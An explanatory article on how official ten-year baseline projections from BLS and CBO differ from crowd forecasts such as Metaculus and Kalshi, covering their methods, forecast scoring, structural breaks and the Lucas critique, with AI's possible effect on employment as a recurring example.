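# Official Projections and Crowd Forecasts When the Economy Changes Course

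## What is a baseline projection, and what is a crowd forecast?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts the country's jobs, publishes a ten-year employment outlook every year. The latest, *Employment Projections* (2026), came out in August and projects that the United States will add 5.9 million jobs by 2035, a 3.5% increase from 2025. In December, forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a public website that collects predictions about AI and work, expected employment to fall by about 4% over the same decade.

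On a base of 170.3 million jobs, those two figures differ by nearly 13 million jobs. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what AI will do. The rest arises because BLS and Metaculus are answering different questions, which is easy to miss when both give their answers as a percentage for a particular year.

### Projections and forecasts

A forecast is what someone expects to happen after considering everything that might affect it, including the chance of a recession, a war or a technical breakthrough. A baseline projection is an agency's estimate of what would happen if the agency's stated assumptions about law, technology and the business cycle held.

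Suppose a car's display shows a range of 300 miles. This is a projection, calculated from the fuel in the tank and the car's recent consumption, and it is accurate if the rest of the trip resembles the last stretch. A passenger who knows there is a one-in-three chance of a detour over a mountain pass, where the same tank would last only 210 miles, can forecast a range of 270 miles by adding two-thirds of 300 to one-third of 210. The forecast doesn't contradict the projection, because the projection assumes that driving conditions stay the same.

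BLS says its projections are "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". They describe what BLS would expect under particular assumptions, including full employment in the final year and technological progress at its historical pace. BLS does not try to predict when recessions will occur. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a BLS factsheet on the same release, explains that the agency's method assumes the future will behave "comparably to the past".

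BLS carries forward relationships in its historical data rather than the past growth rate itself. US employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, about three times the rate that BLS projects for the next ten years. BLS also ties the number of jobs in the final year to the number of people it projects will be available to work, so slower growth in the workforce means slower growth in jobs.

### The agencies and the people who use their numbers

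Students, parents, jobseekers and career counselors consult the BLS figures to see which jobs are in demand. State workforce agencies use them to build projections for their own areas, and policymakers use both sets of figures to decide which training programs to offer and fund. Most of these people probably read the numbers as forecasts, since a teenager who learns that BLS projects 41% growth in nurse practitioner jobs is unlikely to read the technical note.

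The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the most important agency here for economic growth and the federal budget. Congress created it in 1974 and, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), relies on it for an alternative to the executive branch's figures. In its current baseline, CBO (2026) assumes that tax and spending laws will generally stay as they are. It projects that between 2026 and 2036 the annual deficit will grow from $1.9 trillion to $3.1 trillion, and federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% to 120% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year.

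"As they are" includes changes that Congress has already scheduled. CBO (2025) gives the example of the deduction for state and local taxes, whose ceiling was $40,000 in 2025 and drops to $10,000 after 2029. CBO includes the drop in its projections without guessing whether Congress will cancel it. Other forecasters use the word "baseline" differently. *Economic Forecasts and Projections*, from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), points out that a baseline may instead rest on the assumption that policies now in effect will continue. Under that assumption, the $40,000 ceiling would presumably stay.

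CBO's rule makes sense because the agency publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year, and lawmakers judge a bill by how far it would move the budget away from the baseline. If the baseline already included a tax cut that CBO expected Congress to pass, the bill containing that tax cut would appear to cost almost nothing.

CBO (2023) describes a drawback of the rule in a review of the agency's own forecasting record. Early in 2009, forecasters in the Blue Chip survey, which averages about 50 private forecasts, expected Congress to pass an economic stimulus, which implied stronger growth. CBO had to assume there would be no stimulus. Congress enacted one in February, shortly after CBO published its projections.

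CBO tries to forecast what will happen if current law stays in place. It aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and its 2026 outlook includes faster productivity growth as businesses adopt generative AI. BLS holds much more fixed, including technology. Baselines therefore involve quite different amounts of forecasting, and readers have to check what each agency holds fixed.

### Markets, platforms and surveys

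A crowd forecast combines many people's predictions into one estimate. Those people may be traders, hobbyists or professional economists, and the method of collecting their predictions varies with the group.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Say a contract pays $1 if unemployment passes 5% by June, and it trades at 30 cents. The price can be read roughly as a 30% probability, because anyone who thinks the true chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and such buying pushes the price up. Kalshi is the largest such market under US federal regulation. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared Kalshi's implied forecasts of economic data with those from surveys and older financial markets. It concluded that Kalshi offers researchers and policymakers a valuable benchmark that updates continuously and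 gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes.

Forecasting platforms don't require users to bet money. On Metaculus, anyone can register and enter probabilities, and the site scores every forecaster once the outcome is known. Forecasters can earn places on a leaderboard, medals and some cash prizes in tournaments. Metaculus combines the entries by taking their median, the middle value when they are sorted, and gives recent entries more weight than old ones. For the employment questions, it has also recruited five "Pro Forecasters", people with strong records on the site, who must explain their reasoning.

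Each Metaculus forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible outcomes, and the combined distribution for 2035 is wide. On 5 December, the statistics dashboard for Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which lags the live platform, showed 61 forecasters with a median of −2.2%, a smaller fall than the Hub's headline figure of −4%. Half of the combined probability lay between a fall of 11.3% and a rise of 4.5%, a range that includes the BLS figure. Metaculus also asks for conditional forecasts, such as how employment would change if AI progress stopped. An answer to that question is much closer in kind to what BLS publishes.

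Surveys of forecasters are the oldest of these methods. The *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (SPF), which began in 1968, is the longest-running quarterly survey of economic forecasts in the United States. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990 and publishes the mean and median answers. The panelists forecast for a living, according to the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and they answer anonymously. They receive the questionnaire on the day the government releases its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP and have about ten days to return it. They answer most questions with a number, but for some they give a probability, such as the chance that GDP will shrink next quarter.

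Economists in a survey are also a crowd, but not a very independent one. They read the same statistics as the agencies, often use the same kinds of model, and look at one another's answers. In an evaluation from the late 1990s, CBO acknowledged that it examines other forecasts when making its own, and that its forecast may influence them. CBO still draws on the major commercial forecasting services. When it has made large overestimates, the Blue Chip forecasters have typically made them in the same periods.

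It is hard to tell how much of that is copying. CBO's explanation is that everyone faced the same surprises, and a pandemic would mislead fifty independent forecasters as surely as fifty who talk to each other. There is also some evidence that economists don't all run the same model. *Results of a special questionnaire for participants in the ECB Survey*, a summary of answers that European forecasters gave the European Central Bank in autumn 2008, found that they used differing assumptions, mostly produced in-house, and relied heavily on judgement as well as models. Still, a survey of economists seems to give less of a second opinion on an official projection than its number of respondents suggests.

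### Temporary shocks and structural breaks

All these methods have to deal with changes in the economy's course, and it matters a lot whether a change lasts. In a typical recession, output and employment fall and later recover, so a ten-year projection that ignored the recession can still be close in its final year. This is why BLS can leave the business cycle out. The pandemic recession of 2020 was a temporary shock of this kind, with large swings in output and employment but an unusually short duration.

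A structural break is a lasting change in the relationships or average growth rates that a forecasting model relies on. American labor productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, went through one in 1974. It had grown by 2.8% a year over the previous 25 years, but grew by only about 1.5% a year from then until the mid-1990s. Over ten years, the old rate compounds to a rise of 32% and the new one to 16%. Most forecasters in the 1970s expected the old trend to persist, which is partly why their forecasts of economic growth in the second half of the decade were too high.

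At the time, nobody can be sure whether they are seeing a temporary shock or a lasting change. CBO traces the 1974 slowdown partly to the recession of 1973, so the two arrived at about the same time. The causes of a productivity shift are easy to identify only several years later. BLS concedes that if technology advanced much faster than it has in the past, the historical relationships would probably no longer hold and its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results.

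### Keeping score

The error of a numerical forecast is the predicted value minus the actual value. In January 2017, CBO projected that inflation-adjusted GDP would grow by an average of 2.2% a year over 2017 and 2018. Actual growth averaged 2.6% a year, so the error was −0.4 percentage points.

The average of many such errors shows whether a forecaster leans high or low. But it can make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Errors of +1, −1, +4 and −4, for example, average zero. The average absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 2.5 here. CBO's main measure of accuracy is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average of the squared errors. For these errors, it is about 2.9, higher than the average absolute error because squaring gives large errors more weight.

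CBO also uses that measure to put a range around its current projections. In February 2023 it expected growth to average 1.9% over five years. Based on the size of its past errors, it estimated a two-thirds chance that the actual figure would fall between 0.6% and 3.1%. Such a range is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones, so growth could fall well outside it after a new kind of structural break.

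Probabilities need a different measure, usually the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If events like this one happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21. One who believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive will average 0.25, which anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

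Neither kind of score means much alone, because some things are easier to predict than others. Evaluators therefore compare a forecast with a naive model, a simple rule that any serious forecast should beat. For US jobs in 2035, one such rule is "no change" and another is "the same growth as last decade", or +10.9%. If employment ends up 1% higher, the BLS projection will be 2.5 points too high and the Metaculus forecast 5 points too low, so both will have done worse than the "no change" rule, which will be off by only 1 point.

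Projections are also difficult to evaluate because a miss may reflect a failed assumption rather than faulty economics. CBO could hardly have been expected to include the 2009 stimulus when it was legally barred from doing so. But if evaluators excused every such miss, the projection would have no way to be wrong. In its own reviews, CBO scores its projections against actual outcomes, as with any forecast, and then notes where its assumptions about the law may have contributed to the error.

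## How do agencies build a ten-year projection?

BLS and CBO both project the economy mainly from the supply side. They estimate how many people will be available to work and how much those people can produce, and they assume that demand will roughly keep up in the long run. BLS then divides the resulting jobs among about 300 industries and 800 occupations. CBO uses its results to project government tax revenue and spending.

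### From population to total employment

BLS describes its six-step procedure in its *Handbook of Methods*. The basic approach has changed little since the late 1970s. Analysts go through the steps several times, revising their assumptions where necessary, until the results are consistent with one another.

BLS first projects the labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. It takes the Census Bureau's population projections, which include assumptions about births, deaths and migration, and removes active-duty troops and people living in institutions. It then divides the remaining population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and multiplies each group's size by its projected participation rate, the share of the group in the labor force.

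BLS projects those rates by extending past trends. It extends the trend in the logarithm of the odds, because a straight line through the rates themselves could eventually pass 100%. Suppose a group's participation rate rose from 75% to 80% over the past decade. The odds that a member was in the labor force rose by one-third, from 3:1 to 4:1. Another one-third increase over the next decade would bring the odds to 5.33:1, or a rate of 84.2%, slightly below the 85% that a straight line would give.

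In the second step, BLS projects the economy as a whole. It uses a commercial model licensed from S&P Global Market Intelligence and supplies many of the important inputs itself, including the labor force, labor productivity growth and inflation. The model always reaches full employment in the final year. BLS takes full employment to mean that output is at its potential and the only people out of work are those moving between jobs.

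Total employment therefore follows almost directly from the labor force. If BLS projects 100 million workers and 4% of them are between jobs, 96 million will be employed. (The published total is somewhat higher than the number of employed people because BLS counts jobs, and some people have two.)

So the 3.5% increase by 2035 comes largely from projections of population and labor force participation. BLS could project a fall in total employment if it assumed a smaller labor force or a higher unemployment rate at full employment, but its method has no step in which weak demand for workers leaves millions of them out of work. Forecasters on Metaculus can assign that outcome any probability.

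### From spending to jobs

The third step is to project final demand, which is what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers buy. BLS takes the totals from the macroeconomic model and breaks them down by product. For consumer goods, it relies on how spending on each product has responded to incomes, prices and buying habits. It also separates the maker's share of the price from the seller's. In BLS's example, a $20 sweater with a $10 retail markup counts as $10 of demand for textiles and $10 for retail trade. Without that split, the projection would count shop workers' jobs as textile mill jobs.

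In the fourth step, BLS works out how much each industry has to produce. This is more than its final sales, because industries also buy from each other. A carmaker needs steel, and the steelmaker needs electricity. BLS adds up these chains of purchases with an input-output model:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e is the list of final demand for each product, and g is the output of each industry. B shows how much of each product an industry uses per dollar of its own output, D shows which industries make which products, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse, marked by the exponent −1, includes the output needed from the whole chain of suppliers.

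The fifth step converts output into jobs. For each industry, BLS uses historical data to estimate an equation that relates total hours of work to output, wages relative to the price of the output, and a time trend that stands in for technological change. Dividing total hours by average hours per worker gives the number of jobs. Analysts then compare the implied productivity growth with the industry's history and change it if they have reason to expect something different. The industry figures also have to agree with total employment from the second step.

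Finally, BLS divides each industry's jobs among occupations, using a table called the National Employment Matrix. BLS starts with each occupation's current share of the industry's jobs. Its economists read research and news, interview experts and look at historical data, then raise or lower the shares. They consider, for example, whether machines will take over a task, whether a different occupation will do it, and whether the industry will contract it out.

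BLS also estimates how many workers will leave each occupation. In most occupations, departures create many more openings than growth does, so even a shrinking occupation usually needs new people.

### A worked example

A hypothetical economy has two industries, clinics and insurers, and two occupations, nurses and clerks. In the final year, customers buy $80 million of care and $20 million of insurance. Clinics also spend 25 cents on insurance for every dollar of care they provide, which adds $20 million to the demand for insurance. Clinics therefore produce $80 million of care, and insurers produce $40 million of insurance.

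Clinics need 10 workers per $1 million of output and insurers need 5, so clinics have 800 jobs and insurers have 200. We assume that 1,000 workers are available at full employment, exactly enough to fill these jobs. Nurses hold 75% of the jobs at clinics and 10% of those at insurers, where they review claims. Clerks hold the rest. That makes 620 nurses and 380 clerks.

Suppose analysts expect scheduling software to reduce clerks' share of clinic jobs from 25% to 20%. The projection then has 40 fewer clerks and 40 more nurses, even though patients don't need more nursing, because the shares in each industry must add up to 100%. BLS economists check for such side effects when they change a share.

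A change in labor per unit of output works differently. If software lets insurers produce the same output with 4 workers per $1 million instead of 5, they need only 160 people, and total employment drops to 960. But BLS assumes full employment, so projected output has to rise enough to employ all 1,000 available people. If both industries expand in proportion, output rises by about 4% and employment returns to 1,000, with most of the 40 added jobs at clinics.

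| Change | Clinic jobs | Insurance jobs | Nurses | Clerks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |
| Clerks' share of clinic jobs falls to 20% | 800 | 200 | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |
| Insurers need 20% less labor, same output | 800 | 160 | 616 | 344 | 960 |
| Insurers need 20% less labor, full employment | 833 | 167 | 642 | 358 | 1,000 |
| Both industries need 20% less labor, full employment | 800 | 200 | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

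In the last row, both industries need 20% less labor per unit of output, so output grows by 25% and every job figure stays the same. BLS likewise says that if AI raised productivity growth equally in every industry, its projections would show more output and the same number of jobs. Assuming full employment amounts to assuming that somebody will buy the additional output.

### The rule on technology

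BLS assumes full employment and technological progress at its historical pace. It also assumes that broad social and demographic trends will continue, that important existing laws will stay in force, and that no major war, natural disaster or pandemic will occur.

The assumption about technology allows for continued change. If an industry has been reducing its labor per unit of output by 2% a year, the time trend in its equation will tend to continue that reduction. The historical data already reflect past automation, so BLS needs a special adjustment only for a technology whose effects differ from what those data would imply.

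BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* explains that analysts can make such an adjustment by changing the number of workers an industry needs for a given output or the mix of occupations within the industry. In the worked example, these were the insurers' labor requirement and the clerks' share of clinic jobs.

BLS generally makes these adjustments "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change". It accepts that AI could speed up productivity growth, and that its methods could handle different rates across industries. But it has no data to estimate those differences and considers guessing at them "highly speculative". It also argues that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers and workers take time to fit new tools into their work.

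This is a reasonable rule for a statistical agency, but it leaves out risks that a forecast would include. If a new technology had a 30% chance of halving an occupation and otherwise no effect, a forecaster would lower expected employment by 15%, while an analyst waiting for convincing evidence would probably change nothing.

### AI in the 2023–33 projections

In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, BLS economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explained the agency's reasoning about occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, based on what BLS knew in June 2024. They wrote that BLS generally changes its models only if research gives clear expectations about a technology's effect on employment. BLS had done so for photographic process workers as digital cameras spread, but not for truck drivers when people began to talk about self-driving trucks.

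BLS projected that software developer jobs would grow 17.9% between 2023 and 2033, from 1.69 million to just under 2 million, compared with 4.0% for all occupations. Machovec and colleagues expected demand for software to stay strong, although they agreed that AI is well suited to writing and testing code. They reasoned that cheaper software could attract more buyers and that businesses would need developers to build and maintain AI systems. They said productivity gains might outweigh this demand, but found no clear evidence that this would happen.

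The argument depends on how much more software people will buy. If AI lets each developer produce 25% more, employment holds steady only if customers buy 25% more software. For employment to grow by 17.9%, they have to buy 47% more. BLS didn't publish such a figure for developers in the case study, so readers can't tell how much productivity could rise without making its projection wrong.

BLS projected much slower growth for paralegals, at 1.2%, or about 4,300 jobs in ten years. AI tools can search and summarize legal documents, which is a large part of a paralegal's work. Lawyers also use these tools, but BLS expected them to keep reviewing the output for errors and advising clients who prefer to talk to a person. It projected 5.2% growth for lawyers.

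BLS projected that the number of claims adjusters, who assess damage for insurance companies, would fall 4.4%, from 345,200 to 330,000. The evidence for this projection was more concrete. Insurers were already photographing damage with drones instead of sending someone to look, and AI could make a first estimate of the payout from the photographs.

BLS also considered rules and customers' habits. It projected 6.5% growth for civil engineers, in part because government regulations require a professional engineer to approve their work. It projected 17.1% growth for personal financial advisors because older clients, who have more savings and more complicated finances, rarely use automated advice. In a 2023 survey that the economists cited, only 5.9% of users of automated advice were in their sixties or older.

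Even where BLS was confident that AI would reduce demand, it projected modest declines, such as 5.0% for customer service representatives and 4.7% for medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings. The steepest decline among the insurance occupations in the case studies was 9.2%, for car damage appraisers, who numbered only about 10,500.

None of these figures measures the effect of AI alone. The number for claims adjusters also reflects demand for insurance and everything else that affects the industry, and BLS warns that its projections can't isolate the effect of a single technology. If the number of adjusters grew at the average rate for all occupations, there would be about 359,000 in 2033, 29,000 more than BLS projected. AI presumably accounts for some of that difference, but there is no way to tell how much.

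A year later, BLS lowered both of the weaker projections slightly. For 2024 to 2034, it projected growth of 0.2% for paralegals and a decline of 5.1% for claims adjusters. Meanwhile, its estimates of current employment in both occupations had risen by about 3%. Successive rounds aren't perfectly comparable, because BLS revises its data and methods, but its analysts seem to have relied on their judgement about AI here rather than extending an existing decline.

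### How CBO projects the economy

CBO has to start from current law. It notes that most of the rules for its baseline are set by law, and that it worked out some of the others with the congressional budget committees and the White House budget office. Starting from current law requires a cut-off date. In its February 2026 outlook, CBO (2026) based its economic forecast on trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and the laws in place on 3 December. The budget projections also included laws enacted by 14 January.

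Agencies use an economic forecast to project the budget. CBO prepares its forecast twice a year and uses the projected wages and salaries, for example, to estimate income tax receipts (Arnold 2018, *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast*).

At a 2025 seminar, CBO economist Aaron Betz described the two main parts of the agency's forecast (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). CBO projects potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, with a growth model. It projects actual output with a separate macroeconometric model, a system of equations estimated from past data. Actual output can be above or below potential for a few years if demand is unusually strong or weak.

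CBO's analysis of the large tax and spending law of July 2025 shows how short-run and long-run effects fit together. To work out how much the law would add to spending in the short run, CBO (2026) estimated that households unable to borrow or save would spend every extra dollar they received, while others would spend about 2 cents of each extra dollar of lifetime income. In its central estimate, each dollar of new demand adds $1.15 to output over the first year. By the end of the second year, the cumulative gain falls to 50 cents, partly because the Federal Reserve responds to higher inflation and a tighter labor market.

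In the long run, the law's effect on GDP depends on how it changes people's incentives to work and invest. CBO moved from its short-term model to its growth model in stages. It relied entirely on the short-term model for the law's effects on GDP in 2025 and 2026, then gave that model a weight of 75% in 2027, 50% in 2028 and 25% in 2029, with the rest going to the growth model. If the gain for 2028 were 0.8% in the short-term model and 0.4% in the growth model, CBO's estimate would be 0.6%.

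For the second half of its ten-year baseline, CBO projects that actual and potential output will grow at the same rate, with actual output about half a percent below potential, as it has been on average in the past. CBO uses this gap to account for the average effect of recessions on output in the 2030s without trying to predict when they will happen. BLS makes no such deduction because it assumes full employment in the final year.

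### Labor, capital and total factor productivity

CBO calculates potential output from the labor force, the services of the capital stock (buildings, machines, software and other assets that businesses use in production) and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. If a bakery buys a second oven and each baker produces more bread, labor productivity rises, but TFP may not, because the bakery is also using more capital. TFP rises if the bakers organize their shift better and get more bread from the same ovens and hours.

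In a standard growth model, the three sources add up roughly like this:

growth of potential output = (1 − a) × growth of labor + a × growth of capital + growth of TFP

The weight a is capital's share of income. Suppose it is 0.3, labor grows by 0.4% a year, capital by 2% and TFP by 1%. Labor then contributes 0.28 percentage points, capital 0.6 and TFP 1, so potential output grows by 1.88% a year, or about 20% over ten years. If TFP grows by only 0.5% a year, the ten-year total is about 15%. Small changes in the TFP assumption therefore have a large effect on projected output and tax revenue.

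TFP is also the hardest of the three to project. Economists can count workers and estimate the value of machines, but they can only calculate TFP as the growth that the other two don't account for. In mid-2025, according to Betz, CBO started its long-run projection from a weighted average of TFP growth over the previous 25 years. It then added the effects of policies or economic changes that differed significantly from those in that period.

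CBO has made several adjustments of this kind. It estimates that an additional dollar of public infrastructure raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents on average, and it models this gain as higher productivity. It also adjusted for the surge in immigration before 2025. The new arrivals were younger and had less education than the average worker, which lowered TFP at first, but they included scientists and engineers whose innovations CBO expected to raise it slowly over ten years. The allowance for generative AI in CBO's 2026 outlook is likewise an adjustment to a long historical average.

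### The advantages of working this way

The main advantage of the BLS procedure is consistency. The occupations add up to the industries and the industries add up to the economy, so analysts who change one figure have to consider its effects on the others. If 800 experts each projected employment in one occupation, their projections could easily require more workers than the country has, or more nurses than its hospitals could pay for. CBO gets a similar benefit from using one economic forecast for every part of the budget.

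Another advantage is that outsiders can see how the agencies reached their numbers. BLS publishes its assumptions, describes its equations and provides a table of the factors reflected in its projections. CBO publishes working papers, partly to invite criticism from other researchers. When a projection misses, outsiders can often find out whether the error came from population, productivity or something else. But BLS licenses its macroeconomic model from a private company, and nobody outside the agency can fully reproduce the judgement that went into an occupation's share.

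The current-law rule also keeps CBO out of party politics. If CBO forecast legislation, it would have to say which party was likely to win the next election and which promises that party would keep. BLS aims to be impartial too, and calls its assumptions "a neutral backdrop" for studying long-term trends.

It is harder to be neutral about technology than about taxes, because no official text gives the current pace of technological progress the way the law gives the current tax code. The historical average is a sensible default, and it spares BLS from choosing between optimists and pessimists about AI. But it is still an assumption about AI, and people who expect much faster progress have good reason to disagree with it.

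For someone choosing a career, the totals may matter less than the comparison between occupations. BLS suggests focusing on the direction and relative size of the changes rather than the exact values. A student could reasonably conclude from the 2023–33 figures that BLS saw better prospects for lawyers than for paralegals, without believing that there would be exactly 370,500 paralegals in 2033. That ranking would still hold if an error affected all occupations equally, but AI will probably affect some more than others.

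## Why do these projections lag when the economy changes?

CBO starts its productivity projection from a 25-year average, and BLS extends trends that it estimates from past data. Both methods work well while the underlying average stays the same. When it changes, data from earlier years pull the projection towards the old average, and forecasters need time to tell a lasting change from an unusual year or two. The agencies' rules and timetables add to the delay, but private forecasters who don't follow those rules are slow too.

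### Location shifts

A location shift is a structural break in which the long-run average of a series moves to a new level. Unemployment in the United Kingdom has had several. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, David Hendry and Grayham Mizon divide the years from 1860 to 2011 into four periods. Unemployment was much higher between the world wars than before 1914, historically low from the Second World War until 1979, and higher and more persistent after that. A forecaster in 1985 who trusted the post-war average would have kept expecting unemployment to fall back to it, even though the long-run average had risen.

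*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) explains why location shifts do more damage than other sources of forecast error. A location shift produces errors in the same direction year after year. Missing variables, badly measured data, imprecise estimates and unforeseeable shocks also make forecasts less precise, but most of them can leave forecasts right on average. For example, leaving out an important variable needn't bias a forecast as long as that variable keeps its usual average.

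Models that return to a long-run average are especially vulnerable, and they include most of the models that economic forecasters use. A simple version predicts that a variable will close part of the gap between its current level and its average:

forecast change = a × (long-run average − current level)

Suppose unemployment has averaged 5% and closes half of any gap from its average each year, so a is 0.5. The average then rises to 8%. Unemployment climbs from 5% to 6.5% in the first year and to 7.25% in the second. A forecaster who still uses the old average sees 6.5% and predicts a fall to 5.75%, which is 1.5 points too low. A year later the forecast is 6.13% and unemployment reaches 7.63%. The error stays at 1.5 points, half the size of the shift, until the forecaster changes the average. The model predicts a fall every year while unemployment rises. Hendry (2005) pointed out in *Robustifying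 Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* that such forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data.

Clements and Hendry add that whether a change counts as a break depends partly on the model. If the model already includes the cause of the change and its effect, the change is just another input. An analyst who adjusts a projection for generative AI is trying to include both, but has to know the size of the effect in advance.

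### How much of the past to use

Agencies re-estimate their averages, so the new years gradually enter the calculation. Suppose a forecaster averages growth over N = 10 years, and growth shifted by d percentage points just before the last k = 2 of them. Eight of the ten years belong to the old regime, so the average misses the new growth rate by

bias = (N − k)/N × d = 0.8d

If growth fell from 3% to 1%, the ten-year average would be about 2.6%, or 1.6 points too high.

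The forecaster could use only the two new years, which would remove the bias. But two years are a small sample. If growth varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variance of an average over n years is 1.5²/n. That is 0.225 for ten years and 1.125 for two. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

- all ten years: 0.64d² + 0.225
- two new years: 1.125

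The two new years give the better estimate only when d is above about 1.2 points. Below that, the forecaster does better to ignore the break, even when certain that it happened.

| Size of break (points) | All ten years | Two new years | Average of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 5.99 | 1.13 | 1.89 |

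These are mean squared errors in estimating the new average. Next year's growth will also vary randomly, which adds 2.25 to every figure.

Breaks in American productivity growth have been close to the break-even point for discarding older data. The slowdown of 1974 was a break of about 1.3 points. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, note that the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth is about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s. So even a forecaster who knew at the end of 1975 exactly when the slowdown had begun would have gained little by discarding the older data.

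The case for dropping old data gets stronger as new years of data arrive. With the same eight old years, the break-even point falls from 1.2 points after two new years to 0.9 after four. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show for a wider class of models that data from before a break are more useful when the break is small, few observations have followed it, and the data were less noisy before it than after.

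Forecasters rarely know the date or size of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann also tested several methods on simulated data. The break was hard to date: in samples of 100 observations with a small break after the 25th, a standard test put the break after the 16th on average. When a large break came after the 75th observation, the test put it after the 62nd. A method that calculated the best amount of old data to keep generally did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break, because it required more unreliable estimates.

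For small breaks, one of the best methods was to average forecasts from many windows without trying to find the break. The last column of the table suggests why. Averaging the ten-year and two-year estimates beats both for a break of 1 or 2 points, and it is always better than choosing the wrong one.

### The price of a faster response

Besides shortening the window, forecasters can add their latest error to the next forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction. If last year's forecast was 1.5 points too low, the forecaster raises this year's by 1.5 points.

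Another remedy is differencing, or forecasting from recent changes, which removes the long-run average from the calculation. The simplest version predicts the same change as last year. The table shows both remedies applied to the unemployment example.

| Year after the shift | Actual unemployment | Model with old average | Intercept correction | Same change as last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
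| 2 | 7.25% | 5.75% | 7.25% | 8.00% |
| 3 | 7.63% | 6.13% | 7.63% | 8.00% |
| 4 | 7.81% | 6.31% | 7.81% | 8.00% |

Every method misses the first year by 1.5 points. The remedies help only afterwards, so an agency that adopted one could improve only the projections it published after a break. Clements and Hendry say that the simple differencing rule "closely tracks outcomes after the event" rather than really forecasting them.

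The table leaves out random shocks, and this omission makes both remedies look better than they are. Last year's error includes last year's shock, and an intercept correction carries that shock into the next forecast. In a stable economy this doubles the variance of the forecast error and raises the root mean square error by about 41%. The correction is worth making only if the lasting part of the error is larger than the standard deviation of the yearly shocks.

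Adding last year's error to a new forecast can also turn a good forecast into a bad one. Suppose a temporary shock raises unemployment from 5% to 8%, and the long-run average is still 5%. The original model correctly predicts that half the gap will close, taking unemployment to 6.5%. A forecaster who adds last year's 3-point error will predict 9.5%.

Agencies have a good reason to use long averages for long projections, because random errors in the growth rate accumulate. If a forecaster takes last year's growth as the rate for the next decade, a random error of 1.5 points becomes an error of roughly 15 points in the final level of output. With a ten-year average, the error is about 5 points. However, using long averages leaves agencies exposed to location shifts.

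A forecaster could instead keep the long average until a statistical test shows that growth has changed. In the growth example, the gap between the two-year and eight-year averages has a standard error of 1.2 points, the same as the break-even point. If the forecaster switches whenever the gap exceeds 1.2 points, there will be a false alarm in about a third of cases where nothing has changed. The conventional 5% test requires a gap of 2.3 points. It cuts false alarms to one in twenty, but it detects a genuine 2-point break only 39% of the time. Even with eight new years of data, it would miss about a quarter of such breaks. (These figures assume that the shocks follow a normal distribution.)

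### The Lucas critique

So far only the average has moved. Relationships between variables can change too, because they depend on what people expect.

Suppose a government has occasionally sent households a one-off payment of $1,000, and a typical household spends $100 of it in the first year and saves the rest. The government then announces that it will pay $1,000 every year. Households can now spend the full amount each year without running down their savings. A model estimated from the one-off payments would predict far too little spending.

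The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic models in general in 1976. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, sets it out with two equations. One describes how the economy responds to policy, with parameters θ, and the other describes how policymakers set policy, with parameters λ. A change in λ alters policy directly, but it also changes θ, because people who expect different policies in the future behave differently now. A forecaster can't assume that θ estimated under the old policy will hold under the new one.

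Rudebusch tested how much this matters in practice by generating artificial data from a model in which people look ahead. He changed the central bank's interest-rate rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve seems to have changed its own. When he fitted a simple model without explicit expectations to the data, its relationships changed little. An earlier study by Jesper Lindé found significant shifts, but Rudebusch considers its model and policy rules less realistic.

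Rudebusch's result is reassuring about interest-rate policy changes of a size the United States has already seen, but it is weaker evidence about larger changes or changes of another kind. Lucas's reasoning about policy seems to extend to technology. The equations BLS uses to convert output into hours of work describe how employers behaved with the tools they had. If AI could replace a whole job rather than a few tasks, employers might respond quite differently to the same wages and sales.

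A change of regime can also move the averages. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, say that most changes in policy regime involve location shifts, so forecasters may have to deal with both problems at once. ("Forediction" is their word for a forecast combined with the narrative that an agency publishes alongside it.)

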